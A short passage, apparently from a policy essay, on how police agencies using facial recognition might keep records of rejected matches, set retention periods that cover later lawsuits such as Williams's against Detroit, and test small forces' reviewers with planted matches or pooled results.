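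Keeping records of rejected matches also means keeping photos of people who had nothing to do with the crime. An agency could limit this by storing only a sample, restricting access to auditors and deleting the images after a fixed time. That time should be long enough to cover later lawsuits. Detroit must keep its search log for at least a year, but Williams sued in April 2021 over a search from 2019.

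A force that runs nine searches a year will never learn much from its own cases, even with perfect records. It would have to test its reviewers on planted matches, or combine its results with those of other forces that use the same software and review procedure.
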